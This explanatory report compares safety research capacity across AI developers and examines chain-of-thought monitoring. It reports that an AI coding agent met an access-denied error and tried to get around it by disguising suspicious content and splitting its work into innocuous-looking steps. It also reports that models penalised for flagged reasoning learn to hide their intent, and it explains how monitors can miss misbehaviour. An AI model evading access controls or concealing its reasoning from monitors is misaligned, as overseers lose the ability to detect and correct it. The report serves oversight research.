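# Uneven safety research capacity among AI developers

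## What is safety research capacity, and which developers are being compared?

Safety research capacity means the people, model access, computing power and authority that an AI developer has for studying and reducing the risks of its own models. A few developers run several research groups that study how models fail, while others offer models of nearly the same ability with a small safety team or none. The better-staffed companies publish much of what they learn, so in principle others could copy them, but how well that works depends on what a company must already know to use another's findings.

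The *AI Safety Index* (2026) directly compares nine AI companies, graded by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute and its expert panel. The institute asked the companies to list their technical safety teams, with each team's purpose and approximate staff. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, named one team, a Safety Center with ten or more technical staff who work on safety classifiers and on preventing jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions. OpenAI named eight subteams and projects but gave no headcount, so the answers can't be used to calculate how much larger its effort is. Z.ai described its centre's mission as immediate product safety, whereas OpenAI's list includes work on models' internal computations and on "anti-scheming", the prevention of covert misbehaviour by models. The institute does credit Z.ai with some proactive safety research inside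 its products.

Safety research capacity depends on access to models, computing power and authority as well as staff. A researcher who wants to know what a model could do without its refusals needs a version that does not refuse and processors to run it on. Authority is harder to see from outside, and safety teams may lack it even at well-staffed companies. The institute recommends that OpenAI end its leadership's power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and finds it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of executives.

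### Four groups of developers

| Group | Meaning | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Large laboratories | The three developers with the largest published safety research programmes | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Second-tier developers | Companies that train competitive general-purpose models but are not among those three | Meta, xAI, Alibaba, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Mistral |
| Open-weight developers | Developers that publish their models' parameters, so that anyone can download, run and modify them | Alibaba, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Mistral |
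| Application companies | Companies that build products on models trained mainly by others | Airbnb; Cursor, before its sale |

"Second-tier" here describes a company's safety research, not the quality of its models or how careful it is. In July 2026 the Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* described Moonshot's Kimi K3 as only slightly less capable than the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as better at agentic tasks, such as writing software, than anything Google then offered. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers ranked the same three companies above the other six on preparation for extreme risks because of their research records and support for outside researchers, but found no explicit safety strategy at any of them.

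Open-weight models may also be less open than the term suggests. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training produces, and a developer can release them while keeping its training data and code private. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026), which summarises a report by the software nonprofit Mozilla, none of 16 notable open releases included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. Not everyone who downloads a model can run it. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for serving it lists 64 or more specialised processors. Many users therefore access open-weight models through a cloud provider. Almost any provider can sell that access, so an application company can build on a model without dealing with its developer.

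The groups overlap. Alibaba is both a second-tier and an open-weight developer, yet it did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max, then its largest model, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025). The same guide lists open-weight releases by OpenAI and Google. Openness therefore varies by release, and it can change what a developer tests. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had deliberately fine-tuned its open-weight gpt-oss on biological and cyber tasks to estimate the worst a user could do with it, but skipped this step for GPT-5.5, whose weights it does not publish. Moonshot and Mistral fit the open-weight group more clearly. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in the same week of November 2026 that Mistral released those of Large 4, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

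SpaceX owns xAI, the developer of the Grok models, and in August 2026 it bought Cursor, a coding tool built on other companies' models. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that SpaceX renamed the tool Grok Build on 30 November but still offers models from Anthropic and Google in it. OpenAI had planned to cut off access to its models on 12 November, then temporarily extended it. SpaceX is therefore responsible for its own models, which it can retrain, as well as a product that runs on models it cannot retrain and may lose access to.

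### Research, engineering and compliance

A "safety team" can include people with different jobs. Researchers study how and why models fail, including in ways that no user has yet reported. Safeguard engineers build and maintain the protections in a product. Compliance staff show regulators and the public that the company meets its obligations. A company can have many people in one of these jobs and almost none in another, so the total number of safety staff is a poor measure of its ability to use a new research result.

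The institute made part of this distinction in its question, which separated immediate product safety from forward-looking research, such as deliberately training a misaligned model to study it. xAI's recruitment shows what the engineering side looks like. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, by the Washington Post reporters Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, describes a safety team of two or three people for most of 2025, whose job was to prevent major harms such as users building cyberweapons. After Grok produced a wave of sexualised images of real people, the company advertised for more staff, including someone to develop machine-learning models that detect and deal with abuse, spam and threats to child safety. That work is skilled and necessary, but it doesn't require studying whether Grok behaves differently when it detects a test.

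Compliance has grown as governments have passed new laws. A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to tests, safeguards and decisions. California, New York and Illinois have passed acts requiring large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. Anthropic keeps a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its older Responsible Scaling Policy. Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek have not published their own frameworks but have signed a Chinese set of safety commitments. The institute attributes the ratings of Alibaba and Z.ai largely to Chinese regulation rather than to independent safety leadership.

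The categories overlap in practice. A test for dangerous capabilities is research while people are working out what it measures, engineering once it runs automatically before each release, and compliance when its result goes into a legally required report. A developer can run a test someone else developed without doing the research itself, but it then has to trust their judgement of what the score means.

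### Four techniques

Four techniques recur in any discussion of what developers can borrow.

- Many current models write out a chain of thought, a stretch of reasoning text, before they answer or act, and chain-of-thought monitoring means reading that text, usually with another model, to detect intended misbehaviour. OpenAI does this with its internal coding agents, using a strong reasoning model that reads the whole conversation and every tool the agent calls.
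- Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations to explain or predict its behaviour. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards methods that it could test on practical tasks.
- A guard model is a separate classifier that screens a model's inputs or outputs for harmful content. It leaves the main model unchanged, so a company can place one around a model that it did not train.
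- Safety evaluations are tests of what a model can do, such as help with a cyberattack, or of what it tends to do, such as deceive its user. Evaluators often prefer a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the training that makes it refuse, because refusals can hide a dangerous ability.

### Why using other people's research takes research

Economists and management scholars studied the same problem long before AI safety existed. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) asked why some firms profit from outside discoveries and others do not. They defined absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends, and argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. They cited a study in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more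 effectively than those who started with LISP, partly because they already understood various programming concepts.

On this view, a firm's own research both produces knowledge and keeps the firm able to use knowledge from elsewhere. A company that closed its laboratory because its rivals publish everything would lose some of its ability to understand what they publish.

Cohen and Levinthal doubted that a firm could simply buy the missing ability by hiring staff, engaging consultants or acquiring another company. One reason is tacit knowledge, which practitioners have but papers and code do not convey. They meant knowledge of the receiving firm's own routines and aims, which a newcomer learns only by working there. Safety techniques probably also involve tacit knowledge held by the developers who created them, since a paper seldom records every setting that failed before one worked. A single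 expert, or "gatekeeper", can follow the field and explain it to colleagues, but the colleagues need enough background to understand the explanation, and in a fast-moving field one person may not know which part of the company could use a finding.

Delay makes matters worse through what the two economists called lockout. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field misses signs that the field has become important. If it notices anyway, it has less prior knowledge to build on, so catching up costs more than keeping up would have.

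In Cohen and Levinthal's model, a firm's own research matters most when outside knowledge is hard to learn or poorly matched to the firm's needs, and does not matter when anyone can absorb the knowledge without special expertise. A developer with no safety researchers should therefore be able to adopt a finished guard model with clear instructions fairly easily. It should have more trouble using a finding about the internals of another laboratory's model, because it would have to find out whether the finding holds for a different model. Second-tier developers employ people who can train competitive models, which is closely related knowledge, and the example of the Pascal students suggests that such people could learn safety methods quickly if given the job. An application company that has never trained a model would have more to learn.

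A developer may understand a technique without using it. Zahra and George (2002), in *Absorptive Capacity*, a later paper with the same main title, separated a firm's potential capacity from its realised capacity. Potential capacity is the ability to acquire and assimilate outside knowledge, and realised capacity is the ability to combine it with what the firm already knows and build it into operations. *Managing Potential and Realized Absorptive Capacity* (Jansen, van den Bosch and Volberda, 2005) tested this distinction on 462 organisational units. Job rotation, cross-functional teams and wider participation in decisions mainly helped units take in knowledge, while close ties among staff and practices for bringing newcomers into the unit's culture mainly helped them use it.

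Events at X, the social network that shares an owner with xAI, suggest that safety staff can identify a risk without the company acting to prevent it. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, X's safety teams repeatedly warned management that its AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities, and also had difficulty working out which xAI team to contact. Their warnings did not lead to a decision that would have prevented the harm.

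That case also shows the theory's main limit. Cohen and Levinthal wrote about commercial innovation, where a firm wants knowledge because it expects to profit from it. A safety technique may slow a release or make a product less engaging, and much of its benefit may go to people who are not customers. A developer can therefore understand a technique and still decline to use it, and the theory cannot establish whether unwillingness explains more than inability. The theory's empirical support is also indirect, because Cohen and Levinthal studied how firms' research spending, as a share of sales, responded to incentives to learn, and did not observe the learning itself. *Microfoundations of Internal and External Absorptive Capacity Routines* counts more than 10,000 works citing the concept over two decades, very few of which examine the everyday routines that make up absorptive capacity.

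### Five steps of adoption

Breaking those routines into five steps is useful for safety techniques because a developer may manage some steps and fail at others. The example here is chain-of-thought monitoring.

1. Notice the technique. Someone at the company has to learn that reading a model's reasoning can reveal misbehaviour, and see why that matters for the company's own products.
2. Choose it. That requires a view of which risks the company's models pose, and of whether a monitor would reduce them more than a guard model or tighter permissions would for the same money.
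3. Fit it to the company's own model. Staff decide what the monitor reads and what should trigger an alarm, and they keep the training process from rewarding reasoning that merely looks innocent.
4. Check that it works. Commercial innovations get some of this from the market, because a bad product loses customers, but a monitor that raises no alarms may be watching a well-behaved model or missing everything. In May 2026 OpenAI reported that its training had accidentally graded the chains of thought of some released models, an error that could have taught them to disguise their reasoning. Finding it took people who knew what to look for, and who could then test whether the reasoning had become less informative. They found no clear evidence that it had.
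5. Act on the result. OpenAI repaired the parts of training that had caused the error. In other cases the right response might be to withdraw a model or delay its release, and then the person who understands the finding needs either the power to make that decision or the attention of somebody who has it.

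## How unevenly is safety research capacity spread?

The large laboratories do not publish how many safety researchers they employ, so outsiders compare developers using expert ratings, lists of papers, LinkedIn profiles and the help each company gives to researchers elsewhere. Most of these measures put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind far ahead of the other developers. They are much less reliable for ranking those three, or for comparing the companies at the bottom with one another.

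### Expert ratings

The Future of Life Institute published the latest edition of its index in July 2026, using evidence available by 3 June. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute's staff compiled the evidence from public documents and a survey of the companies. Reviewers gave a letter grade for each domain within their expertise, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute converted the letters to numbers on the American scale, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F, and averaged them within each domain and then across the six domains.

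| Company | Overall grade | Score | Existential safety grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The widest gap between neighbours in the ranking is 0.69 points, between Google DeepMind and Meta. Smaller gaps are less meaningful because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether the reviewers broadly agreed or whether one severe grader lowered a company's score. The document also gives OpenAI two different grades, a C in its tables and a C+ in one passage of text.

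A high score also doesn't necessarily mean a large research effort, because whistleblowing policies, watermarks on generated content and military contracts all affect the grades. Z.ai has no safety papers in the institute's count but scored 0.01 points more than Alibaba, which has four. Only two of the 37 indicators directly measure a company's contribution to safety research, one covering its publications and the other its support for outside researchers. Both belong to the existential safety domain, which also covers a company's strategy for extreme risks and its monitoring of models in internal use.

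Missing information may account for part of the gap. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer its survey and received the four lowest scores. Companies that neglect safety may be less inclined to answer, but not answering can also lower a grade directly, since participation is one of the information-sharing indicators. Z.ai answered and still scored almost the same as Alibaba, which suggests that answering alone does little to raise a grade.

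The institute chose companies mainly by their standing in April 2026 on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models. It made sure to include companies from North America, Europe and Asia, and kept DeepSeek even though it had no model in the top ten. The index does not include Moonshot, MiniMax or any application company, so the ratings don't cover safety work at Moonshot, even though its models are strong.

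### Published research

The institute's count of technical safety papers comes closer to measuring research capacity. It includes papers that could plausibly help to avert large-scale harm from misuse of a model, or from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Qualifying topics include interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities, methods for removing hazardous knowledge from a model, and experiments on deliberately misaligned models. The count excludes model cards, which developers publish alongside new models, and papers on hallucinations.

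| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 31 May | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **All nine** | 22 | 40 | 41 | 24 | 127 |
| **Share from the large laboratories** | 100% | 85% | 93% | 83% | 90% |

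The large laboratories published 114 of the 127 papers, or about 90%. Their share was lower in early 2026 than in 2023, but the numbers are too small to establish a trend. If Meta had published one paper in those five months instead of three, the 2026 share would have been 91%.

The totals don't show that which of the three leading developers published the most changed each year. Google DeepMind published the most papers in 2023, OpenAI led by one paper in 2024, and Anthropic published more than the other two combined in 2025. Google DeepMind's output fell each year from 2023 to 2025, while Anthropic's nearly tripled.

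Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the tracking project AI Lab Watch, compiled the list of papers up to July 2025. The institute extended it to the end of May 2026 and did its own search for xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral, the companies with the lowest counts. It describes that search only as additional research and does not mention Chinese-language sources. A safety report that Z.ai or DeepSeek published only in Chinese could easily be missing, though Chinese developers release many of their technical papers in English, which probably limits the problem.

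The definition of a safety paper also leaves out some safety work. People who build protections for a product, as Z.ai's safety staff mainly do, may have little reason to write a paper about them. The institute's reviewers praised Alibaba for disclosing its models' tendency towards misaligned behaviour, but a disclosure in a model card would not count towards its total of safety papers. Excluding such work is reasonable in a count of research on extreme risks, but a developer with a zero in the table may still do safety work.

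Companies also differ in what they call a paper. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, faced this problem in 2024 when it surveyed safety research at AI companies. In the discussion of *IAPS Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, its researchers said they had included Anthropic's "Circuit Updates" because Anthropic's website listed them as a paper. They acknowledged that Google DeepMind might have set a higher bar, but preferred to accept each company's own usage. One reader considered the total of about 90 papers tiny and took it as strong evidence that most safety research comes from outside the leading laboratories. The mapping is now too old to describe the companies' current output, but the problem of comparing short research notes with full papers remains.

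A count of papers also leaves out how much other research a company does. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, tried to measure safety research as a share of each large laboratory's publications. Finke used a Gemini model to classify 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index as safety research or not, based on their titles. The estimated share rose over time at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and clearly fell at Anthropic.

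Anthropic's falling share is consistent with its growing number of safety papers, because a company can publish more about safety while publishing much more about its products. Finke similarly suggested that the teams behind products such as Claude Code had simply become more vocal.

Readers of the analysis raised more serious objections. One pointed out that Anthropic publishes many safety posts only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke's program had not searched. Another argued that the shares meant little anyway and that nobody could answer the question from public data. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific research unrelated to its Gemini models, which makes safety look like a small part of its work. None of the three publishes most of the research that makes its best language models more capable, so safety can look like a larger part of that work than it is.

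The objection is convincing for shares, because calculating a share requires a reliable total. It matters less for the institute's count, which only requires the safety papers. But companies may hold back safety work too. Finke knew safety researchers at Google DeepMind who seemed to find it harder than others to get resources or permission to publish. If they are typical, a decline in that company's papers could partly reflect stricter approval rather than a smaller team.

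### Safety staff

When the Future of Life Institute asked companies about their safety teams, only Z.ai gave a number: ten or more technical staff. Anthropic listed teams for alignment science, interpretability, safeguards and "frontier red team" work (testing models for dangerous abilities), and said it had other teams too. Meta named two teams, one of which combines preparedness, red-teaming and alignment. Google DeepMind appears to have left the question blank.

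The published survey table needs to be read carefully, because an answer about Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro appears under both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The answers about safety teams seem to be in the right columns, since OpenAI's answer names OpenAI managers, and Anthropic's and Meta's answers link to their own companies' websites.

The laboratories would not give out staff numbers, so the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to estimate them for her March 2026 column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. They made up about 3% of the four companies' combined staff of more than 11,000.

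The column gives an individual figure only for Anthropic, 119 people, which leaves 254 at the other three companies. Few of them are likely to work at xAI, which had a safety team of two or three people for most of 2025, according to Siddiqui and colleagues.

Glass.ai's method could overcount or undercount safety researchers. It included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", temporary research fellows, and participants in bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. It also counted staff who keep AI tools secure or try to prevent harm to users' mental health. Many of these people do useful safety work but not research. But a search of public profiles misses anyone who does not describe their job online. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told Olson that the figures were too low but declined to supply better ones. Anthropic said that safety was part of the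 work of all its key teams, which would make any headcount based on job titles unreliable.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gave much lower estimates. It counted about 600 full-time technical safety researchers worldwide, at companies, universities, nonprofits and government institutes. It put 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. Those 90 people are roughly 15% of the total. The British government's AI Security Institute, with 50, had more than any of the companies. The list has no entries for xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral.

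*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* bases these figures on team pages, LinkedIn and published research, followed by what it calls an intuitive guess. Several readers thought the company figures were too low. One put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. Another noticed that the author's estimates for past years had risen with each revision, which suggested that the new total might also be 50% to 100% too low. The post counts a further 500 people in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. The author conceded in the comments that the number for many of the organisations in this group depends on a guess about what fraction of their staff work on AI safety.

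The two estimates differ more than fourfold. The 2025 analysis gives the large laboratories 85 technical researchers, whereas Glass.ai found about 370 safety staff at the same companies, after allowing for two or three at xAI. Hiring between the two counts can explain only a small part of the difference, since the 2025 analysis found the technical field growing by about 21% a year. Most of the difference probably comes from definitions, because the lower figure covers people on dedicated safety research teams, while the higher one includes engineering, security and other protective work. The narrower definition is more relevant for judging whether a developer can use a difficult research finding, even if its number is a guess.

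Whether to compare totals or shares depends on the question. A share of staff gives some idea of a company's priorities, but it can fall even as the safety team grows. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI plans to double its workforce as it pivots to enterprise AI* that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees and planned to reach roughly 8,000 by the end of the year. If it had employed 100 safety researchers at the start, it would have needed 178 at the end to keep the same proportion. But if that proportion fell because OpenAI hired thousands of salespeople and engineers, the safety researchers would be no less able to understand another company's interpretability research.

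A developer's capacity to adopt safety techniques depends more on how many safety researchers it has than on their share of its staff. A start-up with two safety researchers among 40 employees devotes a larger share of its staff to safety than Glass.ai found at the four companies combined. But those two people still have to follow the whole field, run the company's tests and deal with whatever goes wrong in its products.

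Neither number measures how much computing power researchers can use. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a new safety team, then dissolved the team within a year, according to Mint. Promises therefore can't be used to measure how much computing power researchers actually receive.

### Support for outside researchers

Large laboratories also use some of their capacity to support people they do not employ. The Future of Life Institute checked whether laboratories offer these people mentoring, funding and more access to models than ordinary customers get.

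| Company | Mentoring | Funding | Model access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own four-month fellowship; mentors at MATS | Usually $1,000 in credits for using its models | Deeper access for very few testing partners |
| OpenAI | Mentors at MATS | $7.5 million for independent alignment research; up to $1,000 in credits | Deeper access for trusted outside assessors |
| Google DeepMind | Mentors at MATS | $5–15 million a year in grants | Possible access for grant recipients |
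| Meta | None found | None found | Pre-release access for outside testers |
| xAI | None found | None found | None found |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Mistral | None found | None found | Downloadable weights |

MATS, the Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars programme, pairs newcomers to safety research with experienced mentors, which is one of the better ways to pass on tacit knowledge. Of the nine companies, only the large laboratories take part. Their grants are harder to compare, because OpenAI's $7.5 million was a commitment to the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute created, while the figure for Google DeepMind comes from a third-party website.

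The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, could soon contribute much more than the company does. OpenAI told the institute that the foundation had promised in March 2026 to invest at least $1 billion within twelve months. A core focus is "AI resilience", which includes independent testing and basic safety research, although the foundation also pays for work on health. If a tenth of the money went to safety research, that amount would be several times the upper estimate for Google DeepMind's fund.

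Model access produces a different ranking from every other measure. Developers with few or no safety papers of their own give outsiders more access than the large laboratories do. A thousand dollars in credits lets a researcher question Claude or GPT through the usual interface, but not examine what happens inside the model. Anyone with suitable hardware can both examine and retrain an open-weight model from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. DeepSeek also releases checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through training, which let researchers study how a behaviour develops.

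However, access for outsiders does not give a developer its own research capacity. If an academic finds a flaw in an open-weight model, the company still needs staff with the time and knowledge to act on it. Outsiders also cannot study the inner workings of the most capable closed models, which may fail in ways that weaker models do not.

### Which differences are large enough to trust?

The concentration of published research is the firmest finding, because only a very large error would overturn it. Suppose the institute found every paper from the large laboratories but missed some from the other six companies. It would have to have missed 25 for the laboratories' true share to be 75%, and 101 for it to be half. It could conceivably have missed 25, particularly if safety research is defined more broadly to include work on product safeguards, but it is very unlikely to have missed 101 when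 it found only 13. Unpublished work might widen the gap, since larger teams have more results to hold back.

Meta also belongs fairly clearly in the middle. It has published more safety papers than any other company outside the large laboratories, it named two safety teams, and it lets outside testers examine models before release. But it published only nine safety papers in almost three and a half years, fewer than Anthropic published in 2024 alone.

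The order of the large laboratories is much less certain. Anthropic leads Google DeepMind by only six papers, and a different rule for counting short research notes could change that. Staff estimates do not settle the order, because the 2025 analysis is largely guesswork and Glass.ai's published figures do not separate OpenAI from Google DeepMind.

Paper counts also cannot rank the four companies that scored zero. Z.ai has at least ten technical safety staff, while xAI had two or three for most of 2025. The index gives no staff numbers for DeepSeek or Mistral, which may have nobody doing this research or a few people who don't publish their work.

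The size of the staffing gap is also uncertain. Anthropic had between 40 technical safety researchers (the lower estimate) and 119 safety staff (the higher one), or four to twelve times Z.ai's stated minimum of ten. Z.ai's "10+" could mean considerably more than ten, which would narrow the gap. But the gap in research staff is probably wider than the headcounts suggest, because Z.ai's team focuses on products.

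## Can a developer monitor its models' reasoning without its own researchers?

A company without safety researchers can build a chain-of-thought monitor, but it may not be able to tell how well the monitor works. A basic monitor requires a second model and written instructions on what to look for. It is harder to keep training from distorting the reasoning text, measure how much that text reveals, decide what should raise an alarm, and investigate the alarms. Some of this work requires good engineers rather than safety researchers.

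### How a monitor works

OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents with GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its own models, according to Tarre's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). After an agent finishes a session, the monitor reads the full record, including the agent's reasoning, and looks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or the company's security rules. Within 30 minutes it gives the session a category and a severity level. Employees investigate suspicious sessions and decide what to change.

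In one session, an agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it. It disguised suspicious content and split its work into small steps so that no single step looked wrong, then switched to a permitted approach. OpenAI concluded that its standing instructions to the agent had encouraged this behaviour, and it rewrote them. Similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop.

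A monitor that reads a session after it ends cannot prevent any of the agent's actions, but a faster one could check each action before the agent takes it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes three possible responses to a suspicious action: blocking it, replacing it with a safer one, or examining it more closely.

Reasoning text might reveal misbehaviour for two reasons. First, nearly all leading models use the transformer, an architecture that passes information through a fixed number of layers for each piece of text it writes. Information from a late layer can return to an early one only through the written text, so these models have to write down some of their working to complete a long series of dependent steps. Second, models often write out their reasoning even on easier tasks, but a developer can't rely on this habit because the model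 could do those tasks without it.

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tested how much seeing an agent's reasoning helps a monitor. They gave some monitors only the agent's actions and final answers, others only its reasoning, and others everything. Monitors that saw only the reasoning did much better than those that saw only actions and answers, and monitors that saw everything generally did best.

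### What is easy to copy

Most early monitors were ordinary language models given a written instruction and no special training, and they were often weaker than the agents they monitored. A developer that already runs its own models can copy this approach in days. It can also read its models' full reasoning, whereas a company that builds applications on another developer's model may receive only a summary.

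A developer without its own researchers can also easily adopt some improvements that others have found. Guan and colleagues found that a weak monitor caught more when they gave it more computing time, and that the extra time helped more if the monitor could see the agent's reasoning. They also got better results by asking the agent follow-up questions and showing the monitor the agent's reasoning about them. A developer can also replace a large agent that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller agent was easier to monitor and nearly as capable, but used more computing power overall.

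A copied instruction may still work poorly in a different product. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how reliably language models detect misbehaviour and concluded that monitors need to be designed and trained for the task. For example, a monitor for a coding agent might treat deleting a file as routine, but a monitor for an agent that manages medical records should not. Someone at the company has to know which actions would cause harm and write the instruction accordingly.

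### How many false alarms can a company review?

Suppose a company's agents complete a million runs a day, 10 of them harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of the harmful runs, and employees spend five minutes on each false alarm. The number of employees the company needs to review alarms depends almost entirely on how often the monitor flags a harmless run.

| | 1% of harmless runs flagged | 0.01% of harmless runs flagged |
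|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs caught per day | 9 | 9 |
| False alarms per day | About 10,000 | About 100 |
| Time spent on false alarms | About 833 hours | About 8 hours |
| Reviewers working eight-hour days | About 104 | About 1 |
| Alerts for each harmful run caught | About 1,112 | About 12 |

At the higher rate, reviewers would see more than a thousand harmless sessions for every harmful one, and they would probably tire and start dismissing alerts without reading them properly. The company could raise the alert threshold, but that usually means missing more harmful runs. Or it could have a second, more careful model check the first model's alerts. If the second model dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the real ones, about 100 false alarms would remain and the system would catch about eight harmful runs instead of nine.

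A company can estimate its monitor's false-alarm rate without much research, because almost all ordinary traffic is harmless. If the monitor raises no alarm on 30,000 harmless runs, the company can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01%.

The share of harmful runs the monitor catches is much harder to estimate. In this example, 30,000 ordinary runs would contain an average of 0.3 harmful ones, so the company would have to create its own test cases by getting agents to misbehave in realistic ways. Even OpenAI can't confidently measure how much its monitor misses in real use. Tarre reports that the monitor flagged every incident employees had reported separately, and that it scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code. But employees may overlook the same incidents as the monitor, and OpenAI acknowledged that the test was easier than real work in several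 respects.

OpenAI's published figures resemble the right-hand column of the table. Over five months, the system checked tens of millions of runs and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, or roughly seven a day. These alerts made up at most 0.01% of runs, and many came from employees deliberately testing the system. No real session reached the highest severity level. Reviewing the moderate-severity alerts at five minutes each would take about half an hour a day, although properly investigating a serious one could take much longer.

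A system can handle some alerts without a person. Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if the system can have the agent try again with little extra computing. This works when a false alarm wastes only a few seconds of computing. It works less well when the agent has already spent hours on the task, or when the company needs to know why the agent misbehaved.

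Reviewers may also be unable to tell why a model behaved as it did. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* introduces nine tasks in which the reasoning text omits or misrepresents the cause. Human reviewers and leading models with carefully tuned instructions often did no better than chance. The researchers chose these tasks because they are hard, so the results are of little use for judging how well reviewers handle ordinary alerts. But in cases this hard, hiring more reviewers would not help. The company would need other methods, such as changing the prompt to see whether the behaviour changes, and people who can design those experiments. Automated auditing tools may take over some of that work.

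### How training can spoil the reasoning text

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards a model for good results on tasks. If the reward depends only on the result, training doesn't reward the model for making its reasoning look innocent. In 2025 OpenAI researchers found that penalising a model for reasoning that a monitor flags can teach the model to hide its intent. A developer that finds bad reasoning may be tempted to penalise it, but the model could then keep misbehaving without the monitor detecting it.

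Korbak and colleagues, who draw on that finding, also describe less obvious ways to do the same damage. A developer may reward shorter reasoning to save money. Training the final answers to look good can also change the reasoning, since the same parameters produce both. People who rate a model's answers may see its reasoning and prefer answers with reassuring reasoning. Even without these pressures, a very large amount of reinforcement learning could make the reasoning text drift away from readable language. New architectures might also let models reason at length without writing it down.

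The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, recommends that, other things being equal, companies avoid training reasoning text to "look nice" and prefer architectures that keep long reasoning in writing. Training a model's reasoning directly might make the model safer in some cases, but researchers do not yet know when that benefit would outweigh the loss of monitorability. The brief declines to recommend that companies show the reasoning to the public, because public attention could push them to clean it up. An open-weight developer can't avoid that pressure, since anyone who runs its model can read the reasoning.

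A developer can accept this advice without employing researchers. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it supports keeping reasoning readable and being careful about training away undesired reasoning. But to follow the second principle, a developer must know exactly what every part of its training system rewards, and large laboratories have got this wrong.

### Would a smaller team have noticed OpenAI's mistake?

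During reinforcement learning, developers often use language models as graders, which read an agent's work and help set its reward. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally let some graders read the agent's reasoning too. It found the problem by building a program that detects such exposure and running it on past training runs, according to *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside assessment by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, an affected grader had scored 1.5% of trajectories (complete attempts at a task).

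After correcting its reward system, OpenAI checked the affected models for damage. The graders' access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on their scores, and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found its monitorability unaffected, but it did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments, it deliberately applied pressure to reasoning text, in most cases on more samples than the accident had affected. The properties it measured did not change substantially.

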